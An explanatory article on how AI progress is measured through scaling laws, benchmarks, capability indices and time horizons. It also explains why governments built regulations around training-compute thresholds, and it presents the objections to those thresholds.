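# Measuring AI progress as the binding constraint shifts among training compute, data and inference

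## Binding constraints and the measures of AI progress

The binding constraint on progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the resource that currently limits it, meaning that a little more of that resource would make AI systems more capable. Since 2020, developers have had three main ways to improve their systems: use more computation in training, add or improve data, or let a finished system compute for longer when it answers. The binding constraint has shifted among these several times, and each shift has made an established measure of progress less informative. These shifts also matter to governments, because several have written laws based on a single input, the computation used in training.

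### How developers make and run a language model

Most of this history concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them or more.

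In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training covers all later training. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards outputs that score well. Inference is running the trained model. Each token the model produces requires another pass through the network, so a model that writes out long reasoning before its answer uses more computation. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute.

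The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic, and both follow from the accounting that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Passing one token forward through the network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for the whole run. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token.

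Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴. Total inference compute equals training compute once the model has generated 6 trillion tokens, three times the number it was trained on. The factor of three holds for a model of any size. With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes 6ND FLOP and each generated token takes 2N, so the totals are equal at 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

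Both formulas leave out the computation needed to relate each token to the earlier ones in its context. Kaplan and colleagues trained mostly on contexts of 1,024 tokens, where this computation was small. By their accounting, it equals the 2N term when the context is about twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). For a width of 10,000, that is 120,000 tokens, which long documents and long reasoning can reach. Many recent models also activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these, N must count only the active ones.

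### When a constraint binds

A resource binds if it is limited and a little more of it, with the others held fixed, would raise capability. Suppose a developer has chosen a 10-billion-parameter model, owns 1 trillion tokens of text and will use each token at most once. Training on each token takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Suppose also that capability rises with the number of training tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens trained on | With 10% more compute | With 10% more text |
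|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²² | 250 billion | 275 billion | 250 billion |
| 5.4 × 10²² | 900 billion | 990 billion | 900 billion |
| 12 × 10²² | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion | 1,100 billion |

Compute is the binding constraint in the first two rows, and text is in the third. The constraint changes at 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is just enough compute for the developer to process all the text. Text becomes the limit because compute grows past that point while the stock of text stays the same.

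A binding constraint is easily confused with the largest cost or with a scarce input, and the same table shows the difference. In the last row, compute may account for nearly the whole cost, yet more compute would achieve nothing. In the first row, the trillion tokens may be all the suitable text in existence, which would make text scarce in the ordinary sense, but the developer already has 750 billion tokens to spare and would gain nothing from more.

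In real systems, several resources can bind at once, to different degrees. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as model size, data or compute grew, but only "when not bottlenecked by the other two". When one input grew and another was held fixed, returns diminished gradually. The practical question is therefore which resource yields the most improvement for the same percentage increase, or for the same money. The two comparisons can give different answers if one resource is much cheaper to expand.

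A constraint binds less sharply when other inputs can replace the scarce one. Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if more of one reduces the need for the other. The table treats compute and text as strict complements. In practice, the developer in the last row could substitute compute for data to some extent by using the idle compute to train a larger model, train on the same text several times, or have another model write new text. Parameters and training tokens can be both substitutes and complements. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the formula 6ND implies a direct trade-off between them once the compute budget is fixed. When the budget grows, though, they work best when increased together. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid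 a penalty.

The binding constraint can also differ between a laboratory, the industry as a whole and a country. A laboratory short of chips can outbid a rival for them, so its own limit may be money. Bidding only moves existing chips between laboratories, so the industry as a whole is limited by how many chips factories can make. A country under export restrictions may have the money and the electricity but still lack the chips. Similarly, a laboratory that licenses a publisher's archive relieves its own data shortage without increasing the total amount of human-written text.

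### Measuring inputs and prediction error

The simplest measures of progress count what goes into a model: FLOP, tokens or spending. A developer can know these figures roughly before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But they don't show how well the developer used the inputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability was falling about sixfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, but if the central figure is roughly right, a fixed number of FLOP corresponds to a noticeably stronger model each year.

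Pretraining loss measures the model more directly. To compute it, a researcher takes text the model has not seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and averages the negative natural logarithms. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of one tenth contributes 2.30, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

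Every token contributes to the loss, so loss reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters cut loss by about 5 percent when neither data nor training time was the limit. But loss depends on the test text and on how the developer divides text into tokens, so two laboratories' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and tokenization. Loss cannot fall to zero, because even an ideal model could not predict human writing perfectly. A 5 percent reduction also does not correspond to a fixed increase in the tasks a model can do. Loss is measured after pretraining, so it does not reflect the effects of post-training or test-time compute.

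### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it measures output directly until scores approach their ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 later reached 86.4. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93 percent. Leading models have scored between 88 and 93 since 2024, close enough together for the differences to be noise. The benchmark has saturated, so models can keep improving without a visible change in their scores.

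Capability indices get around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues. They give each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relate the three by

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point.

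The benchmarks can be joined because some models were tested on more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy one, and model B scores 90 percent on the easy one and 50 percent on the hard one. The formula then places B about 22 points above A, and the hard benchmark about 22 points above the easy one, although A was never tested on the hard one. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or compute.

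The fit determines only relative positions, because adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing every other model relative to those two.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. The caution deserves more weight than the claim, because the even spacing comes from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, bend the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. This would change the distances between models but not their order.

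Even on Epoch AI's own curve, the same increase in score can correspond to different amounts of improvement on two equally difficult benchmarks. According to its methodology, a model whose score rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight. They also found that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images. Adding many new coding benchmarks could therefore raise some models' index scores even if the models themselves did not change.

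### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its scale on the time a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempted the same tasks about eight times each. For each agent, the researchers fitted the same kind of S-curve as in ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human task length at which its curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter.

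A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. An agent with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The domain matters even more. A note from METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

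Equal multiples of the time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

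The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than any single measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measurements are even less certain for the most capable models, because once a model solves the hardest tasks, no harder ones remain to set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee cites METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR began marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable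 Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

### Points of control

An overseer that wants to influence AI development needs a point of control, where it can observe, restrict or set conditions on the supply or use of a resource. Such a point is usable when the overseer can detect the resource, suppliers can withhold it from a particular buyer, someone can count it in agreed units, and few parties supply it. Advanced chips do well on all four because they are physical objects, only a handful of firms make them, and large users keep them in conspicuous buildings. Published text does badly because anyone can copy it and it is hard to take back. A better training method may be worth more than a warehouse of chips, but it is even harder to control than text because it may be short enough to send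 in an email.

Whether a resource is the binding constraint and whether anyone can control it are separate questions. If laboratories have more of a resource than they can use, cutting its supply has no effect until the cut is deep enough to make that resource binding, and even then good substitutes reduce the effect. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, identifies models that deserve scrutiny without restricting the supply of compute. Training compute does not have to be the binding constraint for this purpose, but it does have to track capability, which it no longer does when developers can reach the same capability with fewer training FLOP.

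## 2020 to 2022: Training compute as the limit

Between 2020 and 2022, the main limit on language models was how much compute a developer could spend on training. Two studies, one at OpenAI and one at DeepMind, measured how much models improved with extra compute, but reached conflicting conclusions about how to divide it between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's conclusion has held up better, and it implied that developers would soon need far more text than they had been using.

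### The Kaplan scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Loss followed a power law in parameters, text and compute, so multiplying any of these by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. When nothing else limited the model, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 16 percent, and ten times as much text cut it by 20 percent. Ten times as much compute, divided in the best way, cut it by 11 percent. The network's shape, such as its ratio of depth to width, had little effect by comparison.

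Their advice was to spend most extra compute on model size. With C for training compute, the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so a tenfold budget called for a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much text. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this seems to contradict the first results, in which text reduced loss faster than parameters did. The advice came from a separate measurement of how loss falls during a training run. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss after S updates of the parameters as

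L = (n/N)^0.077 + (s/S)^0.76,

where n and s are constants. The second term has ten times the exponent of the first, so it soon becomes small, and further updates then achieve little. The first term shrinks only if the model grows. By this formula, the cheapest way to reach a given loss is to train a large model and stop while its loss is still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle. Compared with training to within 2 percent, which they took as normal practice, this required 2.7 times as many parameters but 65 percent less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

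Developers mostly built models as if this advice were right. The table uses figures from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind study that overturned the advice. The DeepMind team trained Chinchilla to test its own recommendation.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
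| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 20 |

The supply of text did not limit the first three. Hoffmann and colleagues list how many times Chinchilla's training passed over each part of DeepMind's dataset, which implies a total of about 2.35 trillion tokens. Gopher trained on about 13 percent of that amount, drawn from the same dataset.

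### The Chinchilla scaling laws

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and, for every level of compute, picked out the run with the lowest loss. The best N grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. For each budget, loss plotted against size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The best N grew as C^0.49.
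- They fitted a single formula to all the final losses, which gave C^0.46.

All three put the exponent near one half, so model size and text should grow roughly in step.

Much of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from their parameter count, which left out the embedding table that turns tokens into numbers. This table is a large share of a small network, and is as big as the rest of the network when the rest has about 10 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* tested five tiny models and found that the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.74 without the embeddings and as C^0.49 with them. The training schedule made much less difference in the same tests, although Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it for the disagreement. Another cause may be the long warm-up phase at the start of every run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal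 Scaling of Language Models* (2024) came close to Kaplan's law by copying the original setup, including a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens even for the smallest models.

### Deriving the best split

The formula in the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. For a fixed budget C = 6ND, D must equal C/(6N), so

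L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

Increasing N shrinks the middle term and enlarges the last one. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, 1 percent more parameters would reduce the loss exactly as much as 1 percent more text. Combining the condition with the budget gives

N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b,

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). The exponents a and b add up to 1. If α and β are equal, each is one half, and both N and D grow with the square root of compute.

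Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the ratio was close to 20 for the other two methods and for Chinchilla itself. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. Rounding β also made the fit worse.

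The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter. This agrees with the other two methods, so the practical advice still holds, but the ratio is imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the compute budget C = 6ND becomes 120N². For a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, N is √(10²⁵/120), or about 290 billion parameters, and D is 5.8 trillion tokens. A budget 100 times larger raises both tenfold, to 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, the same increase in compute would have needed only 3.5 times as many tokens.

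### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4. Because Chinchilla was smaller, it also needed about a quarter of the compute to generate each token.

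Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. A smaller experiment kept more things equal. With 10²¹ FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, close to the size DeepMind recommended, reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, close to the size Kaplan recommended.

According to the corrected formula, Gopher wasted compute by being too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Limited size added 0.05 to its predicted loss and limited text added 0.13, while for Chinchilla each added about 0.08. The predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a small difference given how far apart the two models were on the benchmarks.

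The formula also implies that compute remains the binding constraint only while the supply of text can grow along with it. If D stays fixed, a larger model shrinks only A/N^α, so the loss always stays above E + B/D^β. At Gopher's 300 billion tokens, this floor is 1.95. Matching Chinchilla's predicted loss on so little text would take a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters and almost seven times Chinchilla's compute, and a loss of 1.94 would be impossible with any amount of compute. The formula assumes that the model sees each token once, but repeating text helps to some extent.

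### Why training FLOP became the usual measure

Before Chinchilla, people commonly ranked models by their number of parameters. That became hard to defend once a 70-billion-parameter model beat one with 530 billion. Training FLOP had a better theoretical basis. If developers divide their compute budgets optimally, the formula depends on compute alone, and the reducible loss, L − E, falls as C^−0.18. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a third of the reducible loss. FLOP was also convenient, because outsiders could estimate it by multiplying two published numbers.

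The relationship assumes the best split of training compute between model size and data, but developers soon had reasons to depart from it. The 20-to-1 rule minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Such a model therefore has a higher training FLOP count than an equally capable one that followed the rule.

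### How fast training compute has grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the chip performance each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two rates roughly account for the fivefold growth in compute.

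Developers have also run their chips for longer, with training time growing about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that leading models will reach this limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, so growth could slow unless developers add chips faster.

The largest training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. But training compute has not risen with every new model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

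### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Gopher and Chinchilla had the same FLOP count but very different scores, so the count did not reflect a real improvement. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency, a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It can come from better network designs, training methods or data. A more recent example is gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU.

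Effective compute is an attempt to include algorithmic progress in the measure. It is the actual FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If actual compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Researchers used the idea in image recognition before applying it to language models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute about every nine months.

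In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a version of Hoffmann's formula in which N and D count for more each year. They fitted it to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. But growth in compute had contributed more to progress than efficiency had. They estimated that switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four.

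These results stop in 2023 and cover only pretraining. More recent estimates disagree widely, partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, tracks the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed, which excludes much of what the others count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the evidence and offers a best guess for all stages of training.

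| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language-model study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmark study | Mostly pretraining | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (80 percent range 2 to 50) |
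| MIRI | All training, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of two- to sixfold. The high estimates are somewhat doubtful because they rest on few models, and the training compute of many of those is a guess. Some models were also trained on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual count leaves out the larger model's compute, which makes the smaller one look more efficient than it was. The low estimate from Gundlach, however, leaves out better data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of the gains.

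A deeper problem is that a single number may not describe efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested well-known improvements one at a time on small models. Combined, these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The paper also found that the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach one loss target and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. In the paper's reconstruction, the transformer and the move to Chinchilla's split account for 88 percent of the gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The evidence is thin, because it extrapolates from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to models trained with 10²³.

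Hoffmann's formula gives a simple example of an efficiency gain that depends on scale. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule can reach Chinchilla's loss with about one-seventh of the compute needed by a developer who never uses more than 300 billion tokens. The second developer cannot reach a loss below 1.95 with any amount of compute, so no fixed multiplier describes the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states explicitly that efficiency and compute can be multiplied together in its model only if gains are equally large at every scale.

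Even if a single multiplier is good enough, its value is too uncertain for effective compute to be a precise measure. Actual compute growing fivefold a year grows 125-fold in three years. Epoch AI's range for efficiency gains over the same period is 8-fold to 125,000-fold, so effective compute could have grown anywhere from a thousandfold to more than ten-millionfold. Actual FLOP is much easier to count, but the same amount produces a more capable model each year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would therefore have to keep lowering any legal threshold set in FLOP.

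## 2022 to 2024: Why governments chose training compute as the point of control

While training compute was the binding constraint, it was also the input that governments could most easily regulate. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it ordered developers to report very large training runs. In 2024, the European Union created legal duties for models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the theory behind such measures, known as compute governance. It appeared after both American measures had taken effect.

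### Compute compared with other inputs

Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the finished model, on the four properties that make a point of control usable.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
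| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because it draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. An inspector can also count chips and look up their speed.

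These ratings describe the hardware better than its use. A satellite image can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware. However, governments can regulate AI chips without affecting nearly all other computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

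### The supply chain from lithography to the cloud

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and developing them took decades. Withholding these machines can hold back a country's chip industry for years, but it doesn't affect chips that already exist. Older machines may also be able to produce advanced chips, though less efficiently.

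The next step is fabrication, where TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. An overseer could require an identifier on every AI chip and keep a registry of each sale and resale. To catch undeclared production, inspectors could compare a factory's output with the materials it buys. A government could also cap output, but that would raise prices and discourage investment in new factories.

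Nvidia designs most AI chips and has over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. At the design stage, a regulator can base export rules on a chip's specifications or require changes to the chip itself. A chip might communicate at full speed only with an approved group of other chips, which would prevent buyers from assembling a large cluster. Or it might need a digital licence that expires unless the regulator renews it. Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that attackers could exploit a remote off switch.

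Most developers rent their chips, and outside China three companies dominate the rental market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They bill by the hour, so they already know how much compute each customer uses. A regulator could make them verify customers' identities, report very large jobs and suspend customers who break the rules. Providers may also be able to tell training from inference without reading a customer's data, because serving users produces constant internet traffic and training mostly does not. Control is most precise at the rental step, because a provider can stop one customer's job and later restore access, whereas an exporter cannot easily recall a chip.

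Controlling AI through compute carries risks. Records of who is training which models would attract spies, monitoring could expose private or commercial information, and the power to refuse compute could be abused.

### The first three instruments

The US export controls of October 2022 barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. They also restricted the equipment and software for making such chips, since China could otherwise have built its own. The rule set limits on a chip's processing speed and on its interconnect, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect matters because a large training run is divided among thousands of chips that must constantly share results. Gaming computers do not need this, and the rule exempted consumer chips. The United States revised the controls in October 2023 and has changed them again since.

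The controls were meant to slow China down by making compute scarcer there, so they depended on compute being a binding constraint. They also gave Chinese companies reasons to smuggle chips, rent them abroad and develop a separate supply chain.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, explain how they protected the model from theft and share the results of safety tests. It did not restrict the supply of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached 10²⁶, so the order was aimed at future ones. President Trump revoked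 it on taking office.

The order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster just large enough to report could complete a training run at the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days at full speed, or 39 days at a more realistic 30 percent of full speed.

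The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

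The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria it may use include:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and quantity of the training data
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the results of capability tests
- the number of registered users, with a high market impact presumed at 10,000 business users in the EU

Developers of designated models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. More laws, and detailed rules on what counts towards the total, followed in 2025 and 2026.

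### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but concede that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, and the errors add up. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or about 0.5.

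They argue that regulators should therefore use compute to decide which models to examine, and use the results of the examination to decide which safeguards a model needs. A better measure of risk would be a poor first filter if it were expensive or came too late. Capability tests measure risk more directly, but they require a trained model, small changes in wording can alter the results, and a developer could make its model underperform on purpose. Effective compute has similar problems, and there is no agreed performance measure to base it on.

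Training compute can be estimated before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model. A developer cannot easily evade a compute threshold by using less compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. The threshold also spares small developers, because training runs large enough to reach it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming a low rental price.

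Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although platforms of that size are not necessarily harmful.

### The objections of Hooker and Cohere

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models, and Cohere made much of the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

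Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best average score for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in two years. But these comparisons are based on parameter counts, and models of very different sizes can use the same training compute, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was fair when GPT-4 was current, but GPT-5 later used less training compute than its predecessor.

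Even if the reply were still true, it would apply only to the leading models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that pretraining becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP three years later, far below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this and want regulators to review thresholds often, but they do not think it is obvious whether to raise or lower them. Lowering a threshold keeps it tied to the same capability but brings in more small developers. If models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, regulators should raise it.

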